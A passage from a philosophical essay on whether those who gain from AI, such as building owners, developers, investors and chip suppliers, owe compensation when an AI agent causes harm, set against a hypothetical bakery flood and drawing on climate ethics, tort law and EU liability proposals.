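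As with Caney's and Bell's limit on what ignorant contributors owe, much depends on how broadly one defines the activity. Counting all of the developer's sales, and not just this building, adds gains that could go to the baker. But all the harms from those sales then count as losses, and the baker has to share the gains with every other victim.

Company records sometimes allow a narrower measure of a developer's gain. Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in 2026 came from customers it later found to be violating its usage policies, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026). For harms those customers caused, that share is a better measure of the developer's gain than its whole revenue.

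### Why a gain might create a duty

An AI agent that runs a building saves the owner money nearly every day and occasionally causes a flood. If it flooded the owner's own lobby, the owner would pay for the damage out of the savings and nobody would see a moral problem. The problem arises because the owner gets the savings while someone else suffers the flood. Honoré's defence of charging people for their losing bets rests on a similar idea of matching gains with losses. The benefit principle extends this idea to people who gain from a risk they did not choose to take.

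A second reason is that the owner has a weaker claim to the full $20,000 saving than to ordinary earnings. Page compares rich states to people who draw interest on stolen property, because part of their wealth exists only because earlier emitters never paid the full cost of their emissions. Some of the owner's saving has a similar source. The service was cheap partly because nobody was watching the building at night, and its price included nothing for the risk to the neighbours. If it had, the owner would have saved less. Page's argument covers only gains that result from some injustice, and philosophers disagree about whether that condition is necessary.

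The principle is also useful in practice because, as Page points out, it applies even when the people who did the damage have disappeared or could not have known about it. It also explains better than capacity does why the rich should pay. The bank across the street from the bakery has plenty of money, but none of it came from the agent, so the bank would owe nothing under this principle.

The benefit principle is harder to apply to poor beneficiaries. A rural clinic that uses a free chatbot to sort its patients may gain more from AI, relative to its resources, than a law firm does. Page would excuse states that need the money for their citizens' basic needs, and Baatz's decent minimum does the same for individuals. Either limit would protect the clinic, but both draw on the capacity principle.

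### Compared with what?

Measuring a gain requires comparing what happened with a hypothetical alternative. Suppose the owner paid $120,000 for building services in the year before the agent was introduced and now pays $100,000. Wages have risen since, so the same work without AI would now cost $126,000. A competing agent built on another developer's model would cost $103,000.

| Baseline | Cost on that baseline | Owner's yearly gain |
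|---|---|---|
| The position before deployment | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| No AI at all | $126,000 | $26,000 |
| The next best model | $103,000 | $3,000 |

The position before deployment is the easiest baseline to document, because the old invoices exist, but using it mixes the agent's effect with everything else that has changed since, such as wages. Most people who talk about the benefits of AI are comparing the present with a world that has no AI at all. That world is fairly easy to imagine for one building, but for a whole economy it is guesswork, because without AI the tenants' businesses, the rents they could afford and the prices of rival buildings would all be different.

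If a customer's gain from a model is measured against the next best model, it is almost zero wherever several models do the job about equally well. Every customer of every developer could use this comparison, and their measured gains would then add up to only a small part of what AI saves them. The but-for test fails in the same way when two faulty programs wipe the same database and either would have done so alone, because removing just one of them would not have saved the data.

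Page describes a similar difficulty with climate change. Following the philosopher Daniel Butt, he distinguishes benefits that only fossil-fuelled industry could have produced from those that would have arisen anyway or had several origins. Unless the two can be clearly separated, nobody can say which part of a rich country's wealth is open to claims, and Page concludes that the principle is plausible only alongside others. A single service contract is much easier to analyse than two centuries of national income.

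When deciding who should pay for repair, it may be most useful to measure the owner's gain against a safer version of the same service. If a check for old readings and a staffed night alarm would have raised the annual price from $100,000 to $108,000, the owner gained $8,000 a year by going without them. That $8,000 is the part of the gain that came from putting the neighbour at risk. But nobody can calculate it until they know which precaution was missing, and for a new kind of failure there may have been no safer version to buy.

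Caney also objects that industrialisation can't have made the people alive today better off, because without it they would never have been born. Page replies that one can ask where the benefits ought to be instead of whose life they improved, and that states, unlike people, do not owe their existence to small accidents of history. Caney's objection doesn't apply to the owner of the office block, who existed before the agent did, but it does apply to the software firm if the firm exists only because language models do. One would then have to measure the gain to its founders and backers, who could have put their time and money into something else.

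### Gross, net and expected gains

The developer bills $10,000 a year for the building and keeps $1,000 after costs. Baatz's rule counts only the net $1,000, which is reasonable because a beneficiary that handed over the full $10,000 would be worse off than if it had never had the customer. But the net figure depends on which costs one subtracts.

Measures of a company's gain can differ widely, as Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 show. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion. The company made an operating profit of roughly $2.6 billion, or 15 per cent of revenue, excluding pay in shares and the cost of matching employees' donations. With those costs included, it had an operating loss of $567 million. Its net loss, after an accounting charge on its debt, was $23.3 billion. If a court capped the company's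 payment at its gain for that quarter, the cap could be $2.6 billion or zero, depending on which measure the court used.

Some of the costs subtracted to calculate net gain are gains to someone else. Pay in shares, for example, is an expense to the company but income to its staff. A firm that spends all its income on computing power for next year's model shows no profit this year, even though its owners expect the spending to make them richer. Under a rule based on net gain, a fast-growing developer could owe nothing for as long as it kept growing.

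OpenAI is the clearest example of a company whose shareholders can gain while it loses money. It spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion while aiming for a stock market valuation of $1 trillion, according to Financial Times figures in Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $10 billion and had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion, yet it was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, as Dina reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Investors will consider that price because they are buying a share of future profits, and OpenAI forecasts that its revenue will triple to about $105 billion in 2027. An early shareholder who sells to one of them receives cash now, even if OpenAI never makes those profits.

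Part of the gain to Anthropic's owners appears in its accounts as a loss. The company lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses in corporate history. Nolan attributes $72.4 billion of that to the rising value of its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If someone lends $100 and the promised shares come to be worth $300, the company records a $200 loss because it owes $200 more than it borrowed, while the lender is $200 richer.

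A duty based on the company's profits would not reach those people or the early shareholders who sold in Anthropic's public offering, because the company received none of the money from the shareholders' sales under the terms in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

Charging current shareholders would often take money from the wrong people. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion and, Dina reported, was trading at $1.4 trillion by early December. Someone who bought at the offer price was then losing money on the same shares that had made an early backer rich. The new buyer had already paid earlier holders for the expected profits. Waiting until investors sell would avoid charging them for gains that may disappear, but the money could come too late for the baker, who needs new ovens this winter.

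### Where the gain goes

In the flood example, some of the developer's money goes on to its suppliers. Suppose the developer pays a cloud company $4,000 of the $10,000 it receives each year for computing, and the cloud company spends half of that on chips from Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips.

Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 56 cents of profit per dollar of revenue. At that rate, it would earn about $1,100 a year from the building, slightly more than the developer does. Nvidia doesn't keep all of its profit either, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders that quarter through dividends and share buybacks.

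Cloud companies can gain from AI as suppliers, marketplace operators and investors at once. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Nearly half of its revenue flows through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its prospectus describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners", and a cloud company that owned such shares would also profit as an investor.

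These gains at the top of the chain would be the easiest to collect, since a few companies hold them in cash and publish audited accounts. They also have the weakest connection to any particular harm, because Nvidia would have sold the same chips for the same price if the agent had worked perfectly.

Customers' gains are much harder to see. Anthropic told investors that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its customers kept that money. Businesses also gain when AI saves their staff time. In a US survey from November 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that workers who used generative AI saved 5.4 per cent of their working hours, or about two hours in a forty-hour week. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 per cent. Not all of this goes to employers. A clerk who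 finishes early and reads the news keeps the gain, and a firm that cuts its prices passes it on to its customers.

The public also gains, often without paying anything. Economists measure this as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to its users and what they pay for it. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it by offering Americans money to give up generative AI for a month. The average user wanted $98, which implied a surplus of about $97 billion for 2024, more than seven times OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2025.

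AI use has grown a lot since both estimates were made, so today's totals are probably higher. The $98 figure also depends on participants imagining a month without any generative AI. Someone who lost only one chatbot would switch to another and might want just a few dollars in compensation.

Even so, customers probably hold a large part of the gain from AI, though each holds very little. If the roughly 82 million users behind the $97 billion figure shared the baker's $60,000 loss equally, each would owe less than a tenth of a cent. Even if the owner passed half of the $20,000 on to just forty tenants through lower charges, each would gain $250 a year, which is hardly enough to justify the legal cost of recovering it. How much of a saving reaches customers depends on how hard firms compete on price.

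Charging beneficiaries in proportion to their gains can leave a victim mostly uncompensated when many of those beneficiaries are hard to find. Suppose customers hold 70 per cent of the gain from a product that does $60,000 of damage. The firms in the chain owe $18,000, and the other $42,000 is spread among customers whom no one will bill. Either the victim goes without most of the compensation or the firms pay more than their proportionate share. If the firms' gains are big enough, the second option seems better, since they can at least raise their prices afterwards and the victim can't.

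### Control and gain together

Some writers on AI use benefit to help identify the responsible party rather than to decide how much that party should pay. In *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, published in *Ethics and Information Technology*, Gong (2025) would place responsibility primarily on people who intentionally and voluntarily exercised some earlier control that led to the uncontrolled situation, and who expected to benefit personally when they did so. Gong argues that, in theory, every responsibility gap contains at least one such person.

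The developer and the software firm fit this description fairly well. Each chose to release a system that would act without supervision, and each expected fees. The developer fits even if it lost money overall, because the test is based on what people expected when they acted. This avoids most of the accounting problems, but it doesn't determine the size of anyone's share.

The two conditions exclude many beneficiaries. Tenants with lower bills had no earlier control, and neither did most investors. At Anthropic, the founders' special class of shares carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most matters but no right to profit. The business partners' shares carry the usual rights to profit but no votes, so someone who held only those shares would expect a gain without controlling anything.

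The claim that every gap contains a suitable person is harder to accept. A researcher might publish a model for free, purely to help hospitals, and lose control of what others do with it. If professional satisfaction counts as a personal benefit, the second condition is useless because almost every voluntary act meets it. But if only money or something like it counts, the researcher doesn't meet the condition and the gap stays open.

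The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) recommended a regulation that would make the "operator" of a high-risk AI system strictly liable, meaning liable even if it had not been careless. Parliament adopted the recommendation by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. The draft regulation distinguished two kinds of operator. A frontend operator has some control over the system's risks and "benefits from its operation". A backend operator continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support.

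In the flood case, the facilities company would be the frontend operator, since it could switch off the alarm and earned a fee. The software firm might be the backend operator. The owner would probably have owed nothing, having benefited from the agent but had little influence over how it ran.

Benefit played a small part in this scheme, as a condition only for frontend operators. The resolution justified liability by control over the risk, comparing an operator to the owner of a car. Where several operators were liable, they would divide the cost according to how much control each had, regardless of what each had earned. The draft defined "control" at some length but didn't define "benefits". A charity that ran the agent in a homeless shelter at its own expense could have argued that it gained nothing and was therefore not a frontend operator, even though the shelter's neighbours would have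 suffered the same water damage.

The European Commission did not adopt the definition. In September 2022 it proposed a different law, according to the European Parliament's tracking page, *AI liability directive*. The law would have made it easier for victims to prove causation and obtain evidence, but would not have made operators strictly liable.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament, Bertolini (2025) tried to revive the earlier idea. He recommended strict liability for a single operator of each high-risk system, meaning whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use. The victim would have one party to sue, and that party could pass costs along the chain. Bertolini also allowed for replacing this operator with the "provider" and "deployer" of the EU's AI Act, neither of which is defined by economic benefit.

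The Commission formally withdrew its AI liability proposal in October 2025. On December 3, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly against challenging the withdrawal. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, expected the vote to end the proposal for good.

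## Must a gain be unjust before its holder owes anything?

The owner of the office block can admit to saving $20,000 a year and still deny that the flood next door gives the baker a claim to any of it. The owner signed a lawful contract, paid the price the facilities company asked, and never touched the valve.

Put as an argument, the objection goes like this:

1. People may keep what they have gained innocently and lawfully, unless something defeats their claim to it.
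2. Only a wrong in the history of the gain can defeat that claim.
3. Much of what people gain from AI has no wrong in its history.
4. So gaining from AI does not by itself create a duty to pay when AI does harm.

The conclusion is only that the saving itself does not give the baker a claim. The software firm could still owe the baker for what it helped to cause, and a government could still tax the owner along with everyone else. Hardly anyone rejects premise 1, so most of the dispute is about premise 2.

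An old lawsuit seems to support that premise. A contractor repaired a house belonging to the philosopher David Hume without his consent and then sent him the bill. Hume protested in court that, if he had to pay, tradesmen could go round Edinburgh repairing whatever they liked and charging the owners. Butt takes the title of his paper, *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'*, from Hume's protest and agrees with him about the law. But he thinks the case is a poor guide to what people owe when someone else has suffered a harm. Hume's contractor chose to do the work and hoped to profit from it, whereas the baker never offered the owner anything.

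### Wrongly acquired or wrongly kept

Suppose a bank clerk mistypes a number and pays $5,000 into a stranger's account. Nobody has behaved badly, but the stranger still has to give the money back. Butt uses mistaken payments in *On Benefiting from Injustice* to show that a person can hold an unjust gain without having done anything wrong. So premise 2 is false if it means that only wrongdoing can defeat a claim to a gain.

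A defender of the objection can answer that something did go wrong, because the bank never meant the stranger to have the money. In this broader sense, a gain is unjust whenever its holder has no right to keep it, however they got it. Premise 2 then becomes very hard to deny, because it means little more than that people may keep whatever they have no duty to give up. But premise 3 is no longer obvious, because nobody can say that most AI gains are just in this sense without first working out when it would be wrong to keep one.

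The objection therefore looks stronger than it is. Readers can easily take "wrong" in a narrow sense when they judge how common innocent gains are, and in a broad sense when they judge whether only unjust gains create duties.

Page has done a lot to develop the broader meaning. As Heyward explains, he distinguishes "wrongful enrichment", which requires someone to be at fault for the harm, from "unjust enrichment", which only requires an "unjust factor" connecting one party's gain with another's loss. He suggests three such factors for climate change:

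- Rich countries trespassed, by accident but profitably, on the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon, which belongs to everyone.
- By using up that capacity, they left poorer countries to choose between holding back their own development and harming future generations.
- By keeping the gains, they condone what climate change does to its victims, even if nobody wronged those victims.

These factors fit the flood poorly. Water coming through the baker's wall is an accidental trespass, but nobody profited from the water. The owner profited from running the building cheaply on the nights when nothing happened. The owner also did not use up anything the baker needed, since the baker can buy an AI agent too. The remaining factor is condoning the harm, but an owner could sincerely deplore the flood and still be glad of the lower bills.

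Barry and Wiens (2014) instead test whether keeping the gain helps to sustain the harm. In their example, Bill steals John's car, gives it to Susan, who knows nothing about the theft, and then disappears without leaving any assets. John can't have the car while Susan keeps it, so she should return it. The test works well when the beneficiary has what the victim is missing, but the owner of the office block doesn't have the baker's ovens. If every other source of payment failed, the owner's refusal to pay would help to keep the bakery shut, but so would a refusal by the bank across the street, which gained nothing from the agent.

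### Gaining from somebody else's wrong

Many defenders of the benefit principle accept that a wrong is usually necessary and argue about what follows when there was one. In Butt's main example, a woman hires a topiarist to cut her hedge into a peacock and leaves £1,000 with a note. Her enemy replaces the note, so the topiarist cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour had written to the same topiarist to order the same peacock at the same price, but forgot to post the letter. He comes home and is delighted. The woman then explains what happened and asks him for the £1,000 he was expecting to spend.

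Butt thinks the neighbour should pay, though he reports that audiences divide sharply over cases like this. The philosopher Robert Fullinwider devised the original version, about a driveway, to argue the opposite. Butt argues that the neighbour chooses to keep the gain, even though he didn't choose to receive it. It is inconsistent for him to say the enemy acted wrongly but refuse to undo the effects, if he could do so without ending up worse off than if the trick had never happened. Butt compares him to someone who tells a child that a bully was wrong to steal her ball and throw it over the fence, but won't give it back.

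Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher at Aarhus, thinks explanations like this imply too much. According to Aarhus University's *New research in the Journal of Political Philosophy*, he argues that if condemning a wrong obliges beneficiaries to give up their gains, it should also oblige victims to accept them, and nobody thinks victims have that duty. One answer is that victims can waive what others owe them, just as a lender can forgive a loan without implying that the borrower never owed anything.

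Like Baatz, Butt thinks beneficiaries must repair only what the wrongdoer can't, and only until the victim is no longer worse off. The duty covers only losses and gains that follow fairly directly from the wrong, and Butt leaves open whether anyone may enforce it. To win over sceptics, he offers a weaker version, in which people who keep such gains are merely blameworthy.

Suppose the software firm knew that its agent relied on old readings, left out the check to save money, passed some of that saving on to its customers, and has since gone bankrupt. On Butt's view, the owner should give the baker whatever the owner saved because of the missing check. If the firm had taken every reasonable precaution, the owner would owe nothing under this version of the principle. So whether the owner owes the baker anything could depend on internal emails at a software company the owner has never dealt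 with.

That is an uncomfortable result, and another of Butt's examples helps to show why. Four people live on an island, each farming a quarter of the land, and each needs 200 kilos of a root crop to survive the year. One works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos. The other three do the minimum. One of those three secretly diverts the underground river to water her own land, but she does it badly, ruins her own crop and dies in the attempt. Her diversion also leaves one neighbour with no crop and raises another's from 200 kilos to 400. Who should feed the neighbour with nothing?

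The hard worker has the most to spare, but Butt thinks the lucky neighbour has a special responsibility because his gain came from the same wrongful act that left the other with nothing. If a landslide had diverted the river instead, everyone would have the same crops, and it would still seem natural to ask the lucky neighbour for help before the hard worker. If that is right, the wrongdoing explains little of the lucky neighbour's responsibility in the original story.

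Butt is open to extending the duty to gains from innocent mistakes and bad luck, but says this would need a different justification, since nobody would be taking advantage of a wrong. Barry and Kirby (2017), in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, describe an upstream village that catches fish for years and stores them in the snow. Neither it nor the village downstream has reason to think the fish could run out, but they do, and the downstream village starts to go hungry. Barry and Kirby think the upstream villagers should share their stores, although nobody was to blame. They think the same would be true of a neighbouring town that had received the fish as a gift, so on their view the duty doesn't depend on having done the fishing.

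These examples count against premise 2 if "wrong" means culpable wrongdoing. But the victims in both are starving, and most people think that anyone with food to spare should help the starving. The gain may matter only for deciding who should help first. A $60,000 loss is serious for a baker, but the usual rule is that whoever suffers an ordinary loss bears it unless there is a good reason to shift it to someone else.

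Other beneficiaries aren't innocent. Avia Pasternak argues that people who could have avoided a tainted gain but chose to take it owe more than those who had no choice. Goodin and Pasternak (2016) add that even people who can't avoid a gain may do wrong if they intend, in certain ways, to profit from another's wrongdoing. If the owner learned that the night alarm was off and renewed the contract because it was cheaper that way, the objection would no longer protect the owner, because premise 1 covers only innocent gains. Nor would it protect an investor who backs a developer because it skips safety tests that its rivals pay for.

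### Does the gain itself matter?

Huseby (2015), in *Should the beneficiaries pay?*, rejects the benefit principle, both for climate change and in general. Heyward also lists Anja Karnein among those who reject it. The critics often agree that a particular beneficiary ought to help, but think this is for some reason other than having benefited.

Duus-Otterström (2017), in *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem*, adapts a case by Carl Knight in which a dying wrongdoer harms one person and, by the same act, benefits a bystander. A natural event leaves somebody else just as badly off as the victim. Under the benefit principle, the bystander should help the victim first. One of Knight and Huseby's arguments is that this is unfair, because neither person in need could have avoided what happened to them.

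In the flood case, suppose an old pipe bursts on the same night and ruins a florist's shop on the other side of the office block, also at a cost of $60,000. The block's owner has $20,000 saved by using the agent. Huseby would say that the causal link to the baker's loss is too superficial a reason to give the baker all of it.

Barry and Kirby reply with the example of a law firm whose senior members make it hard for women to win promotion. Some men get better jobs as a result, without having done anything wrong. These men seem to owe something to the women at the firm in particular, and giving the same amount to people who were unlucky in some other way wouldn't settle the debt. The example is persuasive, but some of the men have jobs that the women should have had. The money the owner saved on bills was never the baker's, so the benefit principle is harder to defend in AI accidents like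 the florist case than in cases of discrimination.

Duus-Otterström gives another reason for putting the victim first. To annoy Bob, Ada steals $100 from him and gives it to Clare, whom he particularly dislikes. Clare can defeat Ada's plan by returning the money to Bob, but not by giving it to another victim of theft. This could matter when someone uses an AI system to commit fraud and sends the money to a friend. It doesn't apply to the owner in the flood case, because nobody planned the flood.

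Perhaps the trouble comes from treating the principle as part of corrective justice, which is about repairing wrongs between particular people, as most writers on both sides have done. Fornaroli (2025), in *On corrective and distributive requirements*, argues that it can be defended only as a principle of distributive justice, which is about who has a fair share of what. He makes a similar point about compensation in general in *Neglecting others and making it up to them*.

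If Fornaroli is right, premise 2 is much weaker, because shares can be unfair even when nobody has done wrong. But it also becomes harder to explain why the baker has a better claim than the florist. An owner who gained $20,000 from an AI agent would seem to be in much the same position as one who gained $20,000 from a lucky property sale. A distributive version of the benefit principle may therefore be close to the capacity principle.

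Heyward also doubts whether benefit is needed. If rich countries exceeded their fair share of the atmosphere, one can charge them for the excess under the contribution principle, regardless of what they gained. Likewise, the three firms behind the flood owe the baker something for their lapses whether or not they made money. So the benefit principle makes the most difference for owners, tenants, investors and suppliers, who usually have the least connection to any wrong.

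Borrowing the principle from climate ethics without its background assumptions is also risky. Mintz-Woo, in *Compensation Duties*, points out that the usual debate implicitly treats all emitting as unjust, and therefore every benefit from it as unjust enrichment. That view of emissions is at least defensible because the atmosphere can safely absorb only so much carbon, but hardly anyone would say that every building run by an AI agent takes something from the neighbours.

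Mintz-Woo doesn't think emitting is wrong in itself, but he thinks it is wrong to emit without making the payments that deal with its harms and benefits. On a similar view of AI, running the agent would be wrong only if the baker were left to pay for the flood. A gain could then be innocent for years and become unjust when its holder refuses to pay for the harm. This is probably the best way to meet the objection, because it doesn't require anyone to have been careless. But it puts the duty on those who run the activity, and it isn't clear that those who only gain from it would owe anything.

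### Paying for a risk that one was right to take

The Minnesota Supreme Court reached a similar result in 1910, in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* Five years earlier, the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through. The wind and waves threw the ship against the dock, doing $500 of damage. The court accepted that the crew had acted prudently, but made the shipowner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock.

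Two judges dissented because they thought that a dock owner who agrees to take in ships accepts the risk of storm damage. That reasoning doesn't apply to the baker, who made no such agreement.

*Vincent* is good evidence against premise 2. The shipowner did nothing wrong and still had to pay. But the court also said that the dock owners could not have recovered damages if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against their dock. If the dock had then kept the ship from being wrecked on the rocks, the shipowner would have gained as much as in the real case and owed nothing. The duty in *Vincent* therefore depends on the crew's decision to use the dock as well as on the gain.

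The crew could also see the damage they were choosing to do. In a close AI equivalent, a faulty agent runs a hospital's cooling system and is flooding the basement next door. Switching the agent off would endanger patients, so the hospital leaves it on until morning. The hospital has done the right thing, but it should still pay for the damage to the basement. The facilities company in the bakery case didn't know that any water was moving, so *Vincent* supports the baker less directly.

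In *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (1997), the legal scholar Gregory Keating argues that those who profit from imposing a risk on others should bear the cost of the resulting accidents, even if they took proper care. Otherwise the victims in effect subsidise an activity that other people profit from. The enterprise can then spread the cost among those who take part in it and gain from it.

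This is a strong reason for charging the three firms, which all sold or ran the agent for money. The owner is a borderline case. An owner who chose to have an AI agent control the plumbing in a building next to a bakery helped impose a risk on the baker. An owner who hired a facilities company and never heard that it used AI did much less to create that risk.

Under Keating's argument, tenants and small shareholders have no duty of their own to pay, because they imposed no risk. They may still end up paying, through higher service charges or lower dividends, if the firms compensate the baker and pass on the cost. But if the firms are bankrupt, nobody can pass on the cost, and Keating's argument gives the baker no claim against the tenants.

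Shipping law does make some passive beneficiaries pay. Under "general average", if a captain throws some of the cargo overboard to save the voyage, everyone whose property survived shares the loss with the owner of the lost cargo, in proportion to the value of each owner's property. Suppose the ship is worth $600,000, the surviving cargo $300,000, and the lost cargo $100,000. The loss is a tenth of the total, so the shipowner pays $60,000, the owners of the surviving cargo pay $30,000, and the owner of the lost cargo bears the remaining $10,000. They owe these shares even though none of them did wrong and the merchants may have been ashore, unaware of the captain's decision.

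So a passive gain can create a duty even when nobody did wrong. But everyone in this example joined the same voyage, and the captain sacrificed one person's goods to save the others'. The baker never joined the owner's venture, and flooding the bakery didn't save anybody else's property. General average would better fit a group of firms that share an AI system, if an operator had to wipe one firm's data to stop a fault from spreading to the rest.

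Premise 2 is therefore false as stated. Deliberately using another person's property, or exposing others to a risk for profit, can also limit what someone may keep. The objection still works against charging people who only received a gain from careful conduct, because the replies that most clearly fit the flood case depend on something those people did not do.

### Four kinds of gain from AI

How much this matters depends on where a particular gain came from.

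| Where the gain came from | If the duty requires a wrong | If an unjust link between gain and loss is enough | If imposing a risk for profit is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alleged wrong | Innocent beneficiaries owe if the wrongdoer can't pay | Beneficiaries owe, up to their gain | Rarely relevant, because the harm was no accident |
| Careful but risky deployment | No duty | A duty at most for the part that came from the risk | The firms that imposed the risk owe |
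| Lawful competition | No duty | Usually no duty | No duty |
| A gain received unknowingly | A duty only after learning of the wrong | A duty may exist, but it is hard to trace | No direct duty |

In the best-known case of alleged wrongdoing in AI, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup had ruled that training its Claude models on books was lawful "fair use", but that this did not excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. In September 2025 he gave preliminary approval to the settlement, which covered about 480,000 works at roughly $3,000 each.

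Only some of what Anthropic earned from Claude came from that alleged wrong. The company also bought and scanned printed books, so one measure of its gain from piracy is what it saved by not buying the pirated ones. At $30 a copy, that would be about $14 million, or around 1% of the settlement. Anthropic may also have saved time, which is harder to price. The penalties it risked at trial better explain the size of the settlement, since US law allows up to $150,000 for each work deliberately infringed. The settlement is therefore a weak precedent for making companies pay according to their gain.

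Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero and Yotam Kaplan have proposed something closer to that, using the law of unjust enrichment to strip developers of profits made by training on people's work without permission or payment. Such a claim is based on the developer's gain, which helps creators who can't prove how much they lost. But it is hard to show that the gain was unjust. In February 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed an unjust enrichment claim by authors against OpenAI because they had not alleged that it obtained the benefit through fraud, mistake, coercion or request. In effect, the court required the kind of defect that premise 2 describes.

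Even a successful claim would compensate the people whose work went into the model, not the baker, whose loss came from what the model did later. A developer's profits might have to cover both kinds of claim, and money paid to authors would no longer be available for accident victims.

In the case of careful but risky deployment, $8,000 of the owner's $20,000 saving came from going without the safer service. The other $12,000 came from running the building more efficiently, which gives the baker no obvious complaint. On a view that requires an unjust link, the owner might owe up to $8,000 for each year of the contract, even if everyone had reasonably thought the precautions unnecessary. Keating's argument has no such limit, but it applies most clearly to the firms.

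The objection is strongest in cases of lawful competition. Suppose an insurer replaces thirty claims clerks with AI agents and cuts its costs by $2 million a year. The same decision made the insurer richer and took away the clerks' income, so the gain and the loss are directly linked. But like a baker who loses customers to a cheaper rival, the clerks have lost nothing they had a right to keep. *Vincent* doesn't help them, because the dock owners in that case owned what was damaged. A distributive version of the benefit principle might support the clerks, as might an argument for levies that doesn't depend on benefit.

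An illustrator who loses work to an image model has a better case than the clerks if the developer trained the model on the illustrator's own pictures, because the developer used something that came from the person who lost out. If the training was lawful, the illustrator is owed nothing under a view that requires wrongdoing, but might be owed a share if the test is whether it is fair to keep the gain. The choice between the two meanings of "unjust" probably makes the largest practical difference in cases like this.

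Taking away every gain connected with a harm would also discourage useful work. Mintz-Woo, citing his work with the economist Justin Leroux, warns that firms will have less reason to supply goods that help people cope with climate change if they expect to lose the profits. The same would apply to the security company that earns more when AI makes hacking easier, because its work makes its customers safer.

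People who gain unknowingly have the most sympathetic excuse. A tenant may never learn that an AI agent lowered the service charge. A pension saver may own a tiny part of a developer through a fund that tracks the whole stock market. Mintz-Woo notes that small investors in fossil fuel companies were often in this position, and that the money then passed to shops, employees and heirs with no record of where it came from. He also reports Laura García-Portela's objection that it can be unreasonable to ask people to give up benefits that have become part of their lives.

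Not knowing excuses a person only until someone tells them. The stranger with the bank's $5,000 does nothing wrong before the bank calls, but can't refuse to return it afterwards. However, the law of restitution often protects a recipient who spent the money in good faith before the call. A tenant who spent last year's $250 saving on a holiday would have a similar defence if sued.

Butt thinks the principle is easier to apply to large groups than to individuals, partly because nobody else can judge how much a peacock hedge is worth to its owner. A pension fund has fewer excuses than its savers because it knows which shares it holds, records what it earned from them, and employs people to follow news about those companies. If a developer did serious wrong and then went bankrupt, the fund could work out how much it had made from the developer's shares before the collapse. It could also calculate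 its gain if the developer had been careful, but the victims would then need a reason other than wrongdoing to claim it.

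## Capacity: paying because one can

Under the capacity principle, having the money is itself a reason to contribute. A pension fund that made money from a failed developer's shares could also pay for many harms unrelated to that developer. Nobody would need to trace the fund's gains to a wrong or work out how large they were. A developer that loses billions of dollars a quarter may have no net gain to give up, but if it has billions more in the bank, it can easily buy a baker two ovens.

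### Able to do what?

"Capacity" can mean the ability to pay for a harm, to prevent it, or to carry out the repair. In the flood case, different parties have these abilities.

| Party | Paying the $60,000 | Preventing the flood | Carrying out repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Easily | Could have trained the model to notice old readings | Can retrain the model |
| Software firm | Barely | Could have added a check | Can send out a patch |
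| Facilities company | With difficulty | Could have left the alarm on | Can shut the valve |
| Owner | By borrowing against the building | Could have bought a safer service | Can lend the baker an empty unit |
| Bank across the street | Easily | No | No |

The ability to repair matters most just after an accident. Suppose an AI agent wipes a shop's customer records, and the company that hosts the shop's website has a copy. The host can restore the records for $500, while rebuilding them would cost $30,000. The host had nothing to do with the agent, but it should restore the copy and send the $500 bill to whoever is responsible for paying.

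The ability to prevent harm matters before harm occurs, because a firm that expects to pay for it has a reason to take precautions. The ability to pay is harder to justify as a reason to owe anything, because a bank that had nothing to do with the harm may also be able to pay.

### The argument from climate ethics

In *Global environment and international inequality*, the philosopher Shue says that when parties are all "bound to contribute to some common endeavour", those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. Shue thinks this principle is probably too basic to derive from anything deeper. To show why a flat rate can be unfair, Shue imagines three parties with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, who each give a third of their income to a shared project. The richest gives $3,000 and the poorest only $300, but that leaves the poorest with $600, which is too little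 to live on if survival takes $750 a year. A flat rate therefore seems unfair once one considers what each party has left, and Shue favours higher rates for richer parties.

Simon Caney has tried to give the ability-to-pay principle more support. Kingston (2021) discusses two of his arguments in *International Law as a Basis for a Feasible Ability-to-pay Principle*. The first is that if someone falls ill at a restaurant, nearby diners who can help should do so, even though they didn't cause the illness. The second concerns emissions for which no living polluter can fairly be charged. Either today's poor pay for them, or today's rich do, or nobody does and the damage falls mainly on the poor of the future. Caney argues that the rich should pay because they can do so without giving up anything important.

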